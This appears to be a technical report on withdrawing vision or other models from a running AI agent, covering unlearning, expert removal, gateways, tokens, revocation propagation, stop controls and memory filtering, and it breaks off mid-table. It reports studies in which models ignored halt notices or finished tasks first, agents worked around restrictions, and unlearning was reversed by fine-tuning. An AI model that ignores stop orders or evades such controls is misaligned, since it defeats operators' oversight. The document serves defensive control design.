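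Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much text it takes to undo unlearning. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with a forerunner of GRAM that reserves some neurons and attention heads for biology, and then deleted those parts. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject to the baseline's level. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to unwanted text, needed only 13 million. Preparing the model for removal meant it needed about 6% more computing to learn general subjects equally well.

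Unlearning can fail even when nobody attacks it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. After ordinary instruction-following training on data with the life-science material removed, the score rose to 78.3%. A company that relied on unlearning to withdraw a capability could therefore restore most of it through a routine update.

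### Experts that an operator can leave out

Many large models already contain parts that look removable. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on. An operator might hope to remove the model's virology capability by finding the experts responsible for it and deleting them.

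Removing a capability from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model by deleting experts mostly fails. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested families of experts in Command A+ and found only one, for Arabic, that it could remove cleanly. Without those experts, the loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80, compared with 0.43 for English, the next worst affected language. Removing the experts for code also affected other text. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), removing a single expert that the model had chosen for prompts about religion or clock times did not reliably harm performance on those subjects in particular, possibly because the other experts compensated.

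The reason, according to Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) in *EMO*, is that experts in ordinary models tend to specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation, which occur in every subject. They trained their 14-billion-parameter model, EMO, with an extra rule that all the words in a document must use experts from one limited pool. The experts then formed groups by subject. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's performance on that subject by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for an ordinary model. These figures cover the subject the operator keeps, but a revocation also depends on how far the model declines on the subjects the operator drops.

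*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each owner of a private dataset train one expert alongside a frozen copy of a public model, then joins the experts into a model with 37 billion parameters. An operator can leave out any expert at run time without retraining, and none of the others has learned from that expert's private data. This is a stronger guarantee about data than GRAM can offer, because GRAM's core learns from some of the specialist text.

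Removing the data can, however, leave much of the capability in place. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But the public model alone, trained without the news collection, scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full model. The gap in mathematics was much larger, at 8.2 against 48.5. Removing the news expert would satisfy a publisher whose licence has expired, but not a government that wanted the model to stop writing news.

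*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model in which each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles had its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. Switching off an article's combination removed most facts that appeared only in that article, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. This method suits a request to remove one source, but removing one source would not remove a capability that thousands of sources support.

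Jin and colleagues designed REX for mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. They add eight new experts to each layer, which start as copies of the existing experts that the router picks much more often for hazardous text than for general text. Further training then concentrates the hazardous knowledge in the new experts and lets it fade from the old ones. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts left the WMDP-Bio score at 62.9% because much of the knowledge remained elsewhere. Adding a light round of RMU lowered the score to 32.4%.

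REX also resisted later training better than RMU alone. The score was lowest, at 42.8%, when Jin and colleagues reattached the special experts, trained the model to follow instructions and then removed the experts again. When they trained the reduced model directly, the score rose to 63.0%, still well below the 78.3% that the model reached after RMU alone. The special experts absorb hazardous knowledge during training only while they are attached. Someone who downloads a reduced model and trains it further doesn't have them, so 63.0% is a better guide than 42.8% to what could happen after a public release.

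### Entangled capabilities and other limits

Two capabilities are entangled when they rely on the same knowledge, so that removing one damages the other. Virology overlaps with medicine, for instance, and defending a computer network overlaps with attacking one. Jin and colleagues measured this effect in another model, Intern-S2. The model scored 68.2% on ordinary biology and health questions after REX, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within about a point of each other. REX removed the hazardous knowledge more thoroughly, but it also removed legitimate biology knowledge. Roland and colleagues accept that some pairs of capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method.

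GRAM has had little testing. Its largest model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform tasks. They also stopped before post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Any model that plans for an agent has gone through that stage, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. REX worked on larger models and after training on instructions, which is encouraging, but it is a different method. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the GRAM research, has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

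Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a model from reading about the subject. In a discussion of the GRAM summary, a reader asked whether a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from material in its prompt. The GRAM team replied that the developer of a hosted model could monitor the prompts, and that having to supply millions of tokens of virology is still an obstacle for a user. That obstacle is lower when an agent can use a search tool to find the material itself.

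### Removing sight or hearing

These experiments all removed knowledge of a subject, a language or a source, but none removed the ability to process images or sound. An operator would want to remove that ability from a single network such as Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder that could be left unloaded.

Labelling, which GRAM depends on, should be easier for images and sound, because a training program can tell a picture from a paragraph without a classifier. Results with languages are also encouraging. Arabic was the only family that separated cleanly in Command A+, and Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model. Languages differ visibly in their words, and pictures differ from text even more, so vision may separate more easily than virology does, though this is an untested guess.

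The size and position of the modules are less certain. GRAM's specialist text made up 1% of the training data, and each module in the 800-million-parameter model had 49 million parameters. The vision encoders in the other Gemma 4 models have 150 million to 550 million parameters, so a vision module would probably have to be much larger. GRAM also adds modules only to the MLP blocks, but the attention blocks relate the parts of a picture to one another. The earlier method that Shilov and colleagues tested also reserves attention heads, so it may be a better starting point.

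Sight and hearing may also be entangled. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested models that accept both video and sound. Blanking out the pictures while keeping the soundtrack made most of the models significantly worse at answering questions about the sound. Silencing the soundtrack lowered accuracy on visual questions by 4 to 5% in two models and about 1% in two others. These tests removed inputs, not weights, but they suggest that deleting a vision module could make an agent worse at understanding what it hears. A developer might reduce the damage by regularly training the network on sound with the vision module switched off, as GRAM trains its core without the modules.

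## Where the switch sits and how a revocation takes effect

An operator who has decided to withdraw a model, and knows that the agent can run without it, still needs an enforcement point. The visitor desk has at least six such points between the camera lens and the vision model's weights.

| Enforcement point | What it blocks | Who holds the switch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shutter or permission | New pictures from that camera | The user, or whoever manages the device | Pictures can arrive another way, such as by upload |
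| Agent settings | The agent's own calls to the model | The operator | Anyone who can edit the settings can reverse the change |
| Model gateway | Calls that pass through the gateway | The operator's security team | Local models and direct connections bypass it |
| Access token | Requests that carry the token | Whoever runs the identity service | A token may stay valid after the order |
| Signing key | Acceptance of the model's outputs | The model's provider | Recipients have to check the signatures |
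| Key to the weights | Loading a working copy of the model | The owner of the weights | A copy that someone has already unlocked keeps working |

### From the lens to the gateway

A shutter over the lens works whatever software is running, and a visitor can see that it is closed. But it blocks every use of the camera, including uses that nobody objected to. A camera permission in the operating system is a little more selective, because it can block one app and allow others, but it can't distinguish between two models inside the same app. An agent that is denied the camera may also be able to read pictures that a permitted program saves to a shared folder.

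Agent settings include the routes and loading options that decide which models the agent can call. The operator can change them at no cost, but many programs read their settings only when they start, so a change may not take effect until a restart. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own settings. The weakest setting is an instruction in the planner's prompt not to use the vision model.

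A model gateway is a server that handles all of an agent's calls to models and can refuse them. On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced a gateway switch called AI Kill Switch. According to CrowdStrike's product page, it cuts off selected models and providers, and switching by type of agent is "coming soon". A company could therefore use it to withdraw one model and keep the agent. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch works through CrowdStrike's own gateway or another company's. The switch blocks the agent's route to a model without shutting down the model's provider. CrowdStrike is still developing similar controls for individual computers, identities and browsers.

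If the visitor desk's vision model runs at an outside provider, the security team can block it at the gateway while the speech recogniser keeps working. The block fails if the desk has a second connection that bypasses the gateway, or if the vision model runs on the desk's own computer. If one model both plans and interprets images, blocking it by name would stop the planning too, so the gateway would have to inspect each request and refuse only those that contain pictures.

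### Tokens and signatures

Software often gets access to a service by presenting an access token, which an identity service issues for a limited time. Okta, which sells identity services, documents a token-based "kill switch" for AI agents. An administrator must disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. The switch is entirely manual, and Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure.

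If tokens last an hour, an administrator who forgets to revoke the existing ones leaves the agent with up to an hour of access. Shorter-lived tokens reduce that time, but the agent has to renew them more often, which makes it more dependent on the identity service.

Okta's switch acts on a whole agent. To withdraw one model this way, a company would have to give that model its own token, and many companies don't yet give even whole agents their own tokens. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having independent identities. Revoking a shared key to stop the vision model would cut off everything else that uses the key.

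Revoking a model's signing key leaves the model running but lets recipients reject what it produces. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a scheme of this kind. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that develops internet standards. Each deployment of a model signs every output with its own private key. The signature covers the output, the time, the model's version and a hash of its weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. The provider publishes a list of the matching public keys. If a key is compromised, the provider removes it from the list, and recipients must then reject outputs signed with it.

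The visitor desk could use the same mechanism to discard image descriptions from a withdrawn vision model. The provider would have to revoke the key rather than rotate it, because the draft recommends keeping a rotated key on the list for 30 days. Another weakness is that when a model sends its reply piece by piece, the signature normally comes at the end, so a desk that starts speaking early has used the output before checking it. A builder could copy the design, but the draft expired on 2 October 2026, so a buyer could not require it as a standard.

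### Weights that need a key

With all of these switches, a working copy of the model still exists somewhere. A licensor who wants to disable every copy needs weights that are useless without a key. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, describe a method called AdaLoc in which the key is a small part of the model itself. The owner selects a set S of weights that strongly affect the model's accuracy and records the position i and value θ_i of each:

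κ = {(i, θ_i) : i in S}

Locking the model sets those weights to zero, and unlocking it writes the recorded values back. Without the key, a locked model classified only 1.02% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories, which is about the same as guessing.

Locks of this type usually break when the owner fine-tunes the model, because training changes the weights around the key. With earlier methods, an unauthorised user could get up to 87.01% accuracy from an updated model. AdaLoc updates only the weights in the key, so the lock still works and the owner can distribute an update by sending only a new key.

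AdaLoc can't take back a key that someone has already used. A running model keeps the restored weights in memory, so a licensor who ends a licence has to wait until the program next requests the key. An operator could also save a copy of the unlocked model before then. Wang and colleagues rely on secure hardware to store and release the key, and they don't consider attacks on that hardware. They tested image classifiers and text models such as BERT, but no model that could do an agent's planning.

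### Separate credentials for each model

An order to revoke a model has to specify the model, and the service that enforces the order has to recognize it. One approach derives the agent's identity from its contents. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that includes a hash of the model's parameters in the agent's identity document. Any change to the model then invalidates the identity, so a service can confirm that the model is the approved version.

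The same property makes selective revocation impossible. Suppose the visitor desk's identity is a hash of all six of its models, and the calendar and the messaging system have both granted access to that identity. Removing the vision model changes the hash, so neither service recognises the desk and it loses access to both. Patching the speech recogniser would have the same effect. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) describes the choice this creates for robots that keep learning. Either someone continuously updates the certificate, which requires an unsustainable amount of paperwork, or the operator has to treat each improvement as a deviation from the approved robot.

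A registered name avoids this problem but has the opposite weakness. *Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that the name remains after the model it was given to is gone, so a service could keep trusting "visitor desk 3" after someone had replaced everything inside it. Checking the contents again at each change gives fresh evidence but doesn't establish that the agent is the same one as before.

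*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent one permanent identifier, and trusted issuers sign separate credentials that describe its underlying model, tools and capabilities. An administrative key controls changes to the identity, and the agent uses a different key for daily work.

At the visitor desk, each of the six models could have a credential with the desk's identifier, a hash of that model, a list of what it may access and an expiry date. To withdraw vision, the operator would revoke only the vision model's credential. The desk would keep its identifier, and the calendar would still recognise it. After a patch to the speech recogniser, only that model would need a new credential.

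*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a similar combination of a stable identity record and short-lived, narrow permissions. It lists removing a tool or changing a model as reasons to revoke. It also distinguishes suspended identities from retired ones and keeps records of both for audit. An operator who pauses the vision model while a cleaner works in the lobby needs that distinction. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, likewise distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one.

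*Optional Traps* (2026) gave each of several agents its own signed identity in an experiment, and revoking three of those identities left the other agents' access intact. The same should hold for models inside one agent if the services check what each credential allows. If they don't, a program that holds all six credentials could send a picture using the speech recogniser's credential.

### How an order reaches every gateway

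A large company may have many gateways, and each may store its own copy of the current permissions. A revocation takes full effect only when all of them have applied it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sending system puts it in a queue.
3. The receiving system acknowledges it.
4. The receiving system verifies and stores it.
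5. Every gateway installs the block and returns a receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated period.

They tested what can go wrong after the fourth stage. Their network had two receiving systems, each of which passed orders to four of the eight gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiving system and its gateways and left everything else working. That system acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked successful to the sender. But its four gateways never got the order and let through all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in total.

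The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. It shows that a sender can't treat an acknowledgement as proof of a block. The share of calls that got through, 49.78%, reflects how the team divided the calls between gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in practice.

In another test, an agent chose its own next step after each result. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they denied all 31 calls the agent then made. When the revocation had reached only storage, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times.

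Delays can also occur without a fault, because systems keep temporary copies of a credential's status. *OpenAgenet* recommends that every check record where the status came from, when the system obtained it and how fresh it is.

### Devices that are offline

A revocation order can't reach an offline device, but the designer can make the device's permission expire. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that short-lived credentials limit how long authority can survive the loss of contact. A phone that has to renew its permission to run a vision model every 24 hours will lose vision within a day of going offline, even if its user is honest and just has no signal for two days. The renewal period sets both the longest delay before a revocation takes effect and the longest time a user can be offline without losing the model, so the designer has to decide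 whether fast revocation or offline use matters more.

An operator can also revoke a device's token at the server, and the revocation reaches the device when it next connects. *Nexus* (2026) reports a test of token replacement on an emulated Android phone. While the old token was valid, the phone completed all six queued commands. After the server replaced the token, the phone completed none of six and stopped synchronising until someone paired it again.

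Replacing the token reliably stopped the commands, but the token covered the whole device, so the method couldn't revoke just one model. It also stops only work that depends on the server, so a vision model stored on the phone could keep running unless the app checked for permission first.

### Tasks already under way

The order may arrive while the vision model is describing a picture and the planner is preparing a message based on the previous picture. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, sets out what should happen after a stop. No new tool or model request should start, helper agents should stop, and the software should withdraw any open request for human approval. The software can check for a stop once per step, which adds little overhead but may let a tool call start after the stop, or it can check before every tool and model call. In a selective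 revocation, these rules would apply only to work that involves the withdrawn model.

Common frameworks for building agents don't reliably stop work in progress. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the task as cancelled. This often happened when a tool was running on a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt.

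Pausing for human approval had a related flaw. While one branch of a task waited for approval, an action in a parallel branch could go ahead, even if the person later refused. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out when this happens. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the pause went ahead, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did.

Khan's solution is SoundGate, a separate program that has to approve any action with an outside effect before it runs. In tests, it blocked all the failures and added about a millisecond to each write, but it protects only the actions that pass through it.

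*Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several frameworks and finds that most depend on the running task to cooperate. Only killing the process forces a stop. This is a good reason to run the vision model as a separate process, because killing a process that also contains the planner would stop the whole agent.

### Asking a model to stop

An operator can tell the planner to stop or enforce the stop from outside the model. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared the two in June 2026. Six models worked on a task with simulated tools, and partway through, a tool's output included a notice to halt. When the decision was left to the model, 28 of 120 runs (23%) stopped. In another 120 runs, an interceptor outside the model read each tool result and ended the run as soon as the notice appeared, and all 120 stopped. The interceptor did not end any of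 the 60 runs that had no notice.

Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score was guaranteed by design, because the interceptor ends the run whatever the model would have done. The score for requests depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models stopped in 8 of 100 combined.

An earlier experiment in the same study suggests that models can keep working even after they notice a halt request. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received the request while checking the health of a server. When it appeared in a command's output, neither model ever mentioned it. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but still finished the task first.

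Several of these models are now old, and newer ones may comply more often. An operator would have to test each new planner for this, whereas an interceptor works whether or not the planner complies. It is therefore safer to withdraw the vision model by having the gateway refuse calls to it than by instructing the planner not to make them. The planner should still receive an accurate message that vision is unavailable, so that it doesn't keep trying.

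### Work passed to other agents

The agent may have handed some of its work to other systems before the revocation. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent places a job in a remote queue. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has ended, but the remote system already has the job and can still carry it out. The visitor desk might leave such a job behind if it had sent a day's pictures to another agent for overnight analysis.

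Their protocol first records the point at which the old authority ends. It then places a check, called a fence, wherever an action could take effect, to reject anything that relies on the old authority. In their tests, late actions got through after cancellation alone, and after the authority had ended but before the fence was in place. Ending the authority and adding the fence blocked them.

Another agent may also have its own permission to use the withdrawn component. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent permissions as a graph in which each arrow is a delegation from one agent to another. An agent stays active as long as at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted source, called a root. If G is the graph and reach(G) is the set of agents that have such a path, withdrawing an arrow e should deactivate:

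T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without". The formula therefore gives the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards.

Suppose a building manager authorises both the visitor desk and a parcel-screening agent. Each authorises a shared vision service, which in turn authorises a label reader. If the manager withdraws the desk's permission to use the vision service, the service still has a path through parcel screening. T is empty, so the vision service and the label reader both stay active, and only the desk loses access. A simpler system that disabled everything downstream of the withdrawn permission would also stop parcel screening from using them.

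Suppose the manager withdraws both permissions at once. If the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it finds another valid path each time and deactivates nothing, so the vision service keeps running without authority. The software has to remove both arrows before it looks for surviving paths. For a set of withdrawn arrows R, it should deactivate reach(G) \ reach(G \ R), which here contains the vision service and the label reader.

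Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule by replaying 500 recorded LangGraph workflows. The rule kept the shared agent authorized in all 320 cases where a simple cascade would have cut it off even though it had another valid source of authority. They also describe the opposite error, in which a company checks only its own records and doesn't notice that an agent at another company has lost its authority. VERA determines which agents should lose authority but doesn't deliver the revocation order.

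VERA's rule works when a manager no longer wants the visitor desk to use vision, but not when the vision model has a security flaw. In that case, the operator should withdraw the model itself, however many valid permissions lead to it. The rule also doesn't cover permissions that require every party's consent. If the camera may run only when both the building and the visitor consent, either should be able to end the permission.

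Zhu and Wang's protocol covers both kinds of permission by recording which combinations of authorities are sufficient for each piece of work. It also requires an explicit transfer before work can continue under a different authority. Without that step, a job the desk started could continue as if parcel screening had ordered it.

### Confirming the revocation

Zhu and Wang classify a revocation as complete, incomplete or indeterminate. If a system doesn't respond, the verdict is indeterminate, and waiting longer doesn't change it to complete. The monitor that Liu, Yu and Zhang built reports completion only when it has a receipt from every gateway and has observed the outcome of every expected call. A late receipt doesn't undo an action that has already got through. Neither system's verdict covers a gateway or connection that nobody registered.

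An operator can supplement these records with a direct test. *AgentDID* includes a probe that checks whether an agent's tools are working by asking it to complete a small task with fresh data. After a revocation, the operator can use a similar probe to check that the vision model is no longer available, by showing the visitor desk a new picture and asking what is in it. If the desk describes the picture correctly, either the revocation has failed or another component is supplying the capability. If it can't, that suggests the revocation worked but doesn't prove it, because the vision model may only have been busy.

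### Captions and images left in memory

Blocking the vision model doesn't remove what it has already produced. The visitor desk's memory may hold camera frames, captions such as "sealed cardboard box with a courier label", and summaries that the planner wrote from those captions. The planner can read all the text without the vision model.

Marking these records as revoked may not help, because the five memory systems in the September 2026 study by Shen and colleagues failed in different ways. In the main test, Graphiti (by default) and mem0 (only after the team changed a setting) returned revoked facts alongside current ones. Both always ranked the revoked fact first, and the language models then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

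The other three had different problems. Zep marked revoked facts but didn't pass the marks to applications, so applications couldn't filter by them. Cognee and langmem removed old facts when the team entered the changes directly. But when the team described the changes in ordinary text, cognee, langmem and mem0 didn't record the revocation in any of the nine scenarios.

Filtering out revoked facts before the language model could read them reduced unsafe actions to zero. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts only reduced unsafe actions from 43.1% to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which facts were outdated.

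To use such a filter, the visitor desk would have to label each memory entry with the model that produced it. The operator could then withhold all of the vision model's captions at once. The label would also have to carry over to anything the planner derives from a caption, because Shen and colleagues found that the problem persisted when agents wrote new records from revoked ones. The filter wouldn't remove captions that the planner has already received in the current conversation, so the operator may also have to end the session or clear its history.

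The reason for the revocation also determines what should happen to the old records. If the vision model was faulty, the operator can withhold its captions and keep them for an investigation. If a visitor objected to the camera, the operator would have to delete the frames, the captions, any face data and the summaries based on them, including backup copies. Withholding the captions isn't enough in that case, because the desk would still be storing them.

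## What a revocation removes, what survives and how the agent behaves

When an operator revokes a component, the agent may keep the capability the operator meant to remove because another component also supplies it. The agent may also lose other capabilities that depended on the revoked component. The operator can predict many of these effects by listing the components each capability needs.

### Finding the cut sets of a capability

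A route is a combination of components that can together provide a capability. The formula for a capability joins the components in each route with AND (∧), because they all have to work, and joins the routes with OR (∨), because the agent needs only one.

To end the capability, the operator has to break every route, and removing any one component breaks a route. A cut set is a set of components whose joint removal breaks all the routes. The term comes from reliability engineering, where engineers look for combinations of failures that would stop a machine. An operator can find the cut sets in two steps:

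1. Pick one component from each route, in every possible way.
2. Discard any pick that contains a smaller one.

The sets that remain are the minimal cut sets. None of them includes a component that the operator could have left in service.

### Reading a letter

Suppose a visitor holds a printed letter up to the visitor desk's camera. The desk may have three ways to read it. The planner (P) can ask the vision model (V) for the text, look at the picture through its own image input (I), or send the picture to an outside text-reading service (O). The formula is:

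read = (P ∧ V) ∨ (P ∧ I) ∨ (P ∧ O)

Each of the three routes has two components, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick one component from each. Seven of these picks contain P and reduce to {P}, because removing the planner alone closes every route. The eighth is {V, I, O}. Removing the planner would also stop the whole desk, so an operator who wants to end letter-reading but keep the conversation has to remove V, I and O. Removing only the vision model leaves two routes open.

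Every route also needs a picture, so closing the camera shutter would work too, unless visitors can upload a scan. A letter that arrives as a text file needs no picture, so before writing the formula, the operator has to decide whether "reading a letter" includes that case.

Some agents are designed with several ways to do the same task. *Tactile* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer by trying three methods in order. It starts with the text that programs provide for screen readers, then tries text recognition on an image of the screen, and uses a vision model as the last resort. Withdrawing the vision model would leave text recognition running, so the agent could still process images of the screen.

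### Opening the staff door

Suppose the desk also opens a door for staff after hours. The vision model compares the person's face with staff photographs, and an added voice-matching model (W) compares their voice with recordings. The door controller (D) opens the door only if both match the same employee:

open = V ∧ W ∧ D

There is only one route to the capability, so each component of that route is a cut set by itself. Revoking the vision model therefore ends the capability, and the door has to stay shut.

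The software may not behave that way unless its builder planned for the missing check. A program that skips unavailable checks would turn the rule into W ∧ D, and a recording of an employee's voice might then be enough to get in. The door controller should therefore treat a check that can't run as failed. The rule concerns entry, and people inside need a way out that doesn't depend on the agent.

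### Two errors at once

A revocation fails to remove the unwanted capability if the removed components don't include a complete cut set for it. It removes too much if they include a complete cut set for a capability the operator meant to keep. The table shows the effect of withdrawing only the vision model, where S is the speech recogniser and K is a keyboard.

| Capability | Formula | Minimal cut sets | After withdrawing V |
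|---|---|---|---|
| Read a printed letter | P ∧ (V ∨ I ∨ O) | {P}, {V, I, O} | Survives |
| Open the staff door | V ∧ W ∧ D | {V}, {W}, {D} | Lost |
| Take a spoken or typed request | P ∧ (S ∨ K) | {P}, {S, K} | Survives |

An operator who withdrew the vision model to stop the desk from reading letters would make both errors, because the desk would still read letters and staff could no longer get in after hours.

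The method covers only the routes someone has listed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that agents have sometimes worked around restrictions to reach what they were looking for. "Lost" in such a table therefore means "lost by every known route".

### Experiments that withdrew a tool

A formula shows whether a capability is still possible, but not how well the agent will perform it. Few researchers have measured performance after deliberately revoking a model. Most experiments remove an input, such as a camera feed, and leave every model in place.

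*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software, includes one of the closest tests to a revocation. Some of its agents work from a command line and have a tool for opening image files, and the team ran the same tasks with this tool on and off. Some tasks came with an engineering drawing in the opening message, and others had only text. Scores run from 0 to 100.

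| Planner | With a drawing, tool on | With a drawing, tool off | No drawing, tool on | No drawing, tool off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3 | 66.7 | 41.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40.0 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 26.5 | 31.5 |

The agents could still work from drawings after losing the image tool, because the planner received the drawing in the message and could process it without help. This is the same problem as the letter in the visitor desk example, but in a real system. Switching off the tool would have done very little to stop an agent using drawings.

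On the tasks without a drawing, agents mainly used the tool to look at pictures of their own work. Two of the three planners did better without it. Gao and colleagues suggest that a picture can prompt unnecessary changes and can't confirm that a depth or an angle is exact. The differences in the table range from 1.6 to 6.6 points and come from subsets of the tasks, so they don't show that removing the tool reliably improves results.

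A surviving route can also be much worse than the one it replaces. In a related test where agents operated the software through its windows and menus, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.7 with the drawing in its message and 15.0 when it had to find and open the drawing as a file.

In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) withdrew tools from agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. Their system, AgentWarden, rewrites the agent's instructions to list only the permitted tools and adds the others to a list of tools the agent can't call. For summarising a document, it cut the tools from 15 to 4. A separate checker, the safety router, inspects each call before it runs.

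In 500 automated tasks, AgentWarden intercepted 447 tool calls and blocked 26.2% of them, including all 70 attempts to run shell commands. It also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files, so an operator who relied on the router would have blocked more than they intended. Sidik and Rokach attribute these errors to the router's training data, 95% of which was one kind of example.

In another test, AgentWarden only slightly reduced how much ordinary work the agent completed. On AgentDojo, a public set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the agent completed 90.7% without AgentWarden and 89.7% with it, a difference of one travel task. These tasks may not need the tools that AgentWarden restricts most, so a company would have to measure the effect on its own work.

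### Agents that read screen text instead of screenshots

An agent that operates ordinary computer programs can read the screen from a screenshot or from the accessibility tree, a structured text list of on-screen buttons, fields and labels. Programs provide this list for the screen readers that blind people use. Revoking an agent's vision model leaves the agent with the accessibility tree as its main way to read the screen.

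*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 1,756 tasks in six business systems, such as customer records and equipment inventories. Each task changed or queried a real database, so a program could check the outcome. The table gives success rates for the paper's best agent, EntAgent-RL.

| Business system | Screenshots and text | Text only | Screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EspoCRM | 70.0% | 53.7% | 5.2% |
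| ZenTao | 56.1% | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| OpenProject | 57.9% | 49.6% | 21.6% |
| Veops CMDB | 57.0% | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| iTOP | 53.4% | 34.8% | 11.1% |
| Snipe-IT | 27.8% | 23.7% | 8.3% |
| Average | 53.7% | 35.2% | 15.6% |

Without screenshots, the agent kept about two-thirds of its average success rate, but the loss varied widely by system. It was 4 percentage points in Snipe-IT and 42 in ZenTao. A company that used only ZenTao would find the agent close to useless after withdrawing vision, though one that used OpenProject might accept the result.

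The effect also depends on the model. EntAgent-RL is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The original model succeeded in 22.3% of tasks with screenshots and text, and in 27.2% with text alone, so removing the screenshots helped it. Both models are old by current standards. Mo and colleagues also set the inputs before each run, so their figures measure how agents perform with an input missing from the start, which is easier to handle than losing one mid-task.

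One reason for the gap is that the text is often incomplete. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of screens used to train computer-operating agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements counted as needing a description had none. For input controls, the figure was 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. Some of the elements may be decorative and need no description, so the true share may be somewhat lower. An agent that has only the text may detect a form field but be unable to determine what belongs in it.

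There is little evidence from newer agents because their developers now favour screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of computer-operating agents on several platforms, can run with screenshots, text or both, but it reports results only for screenshots because the text may be missing or incomplete on some platforms. Gao and colleagues found that adding the text to screenshots helped Kimi K3, made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol and lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score. It also raised the cost of each task by 51% to 148%. These results don't show how well a recent planner would perform with the text alone.

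### Robots that lose a camera

Robot studies provide better evidence on sudden losses, because researchers have cut off camera input while the robots were working. The robots run vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. The studies simulated faults, not revocations, and the models kept all their weights and most of their other inputs.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a test with 18 kitchen tasks and 900 simulated scenes. The robot first attempted each scene with all its cameras. If it succeeded, the team repeated the scene from the same starting point and removed one or more cameras partway through, after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the robot had needed. The software told the model which cameras were missing, as a well-designed revocation would.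 For each task, the measure was:

retained success = scenes still solved after the loss / scenes solved with all cameras

The table shows this measure for pick-and-place tasks when the loss came at the 30% point. MINT, the team's own method, trains a model with some cameras missing and can also predict the missing view.

| Cameras lost | GR00T N1.5 | GR00T N1.5 with MINT | π0.5 | π0.5 with MINT |
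|---|---|---|---|---|
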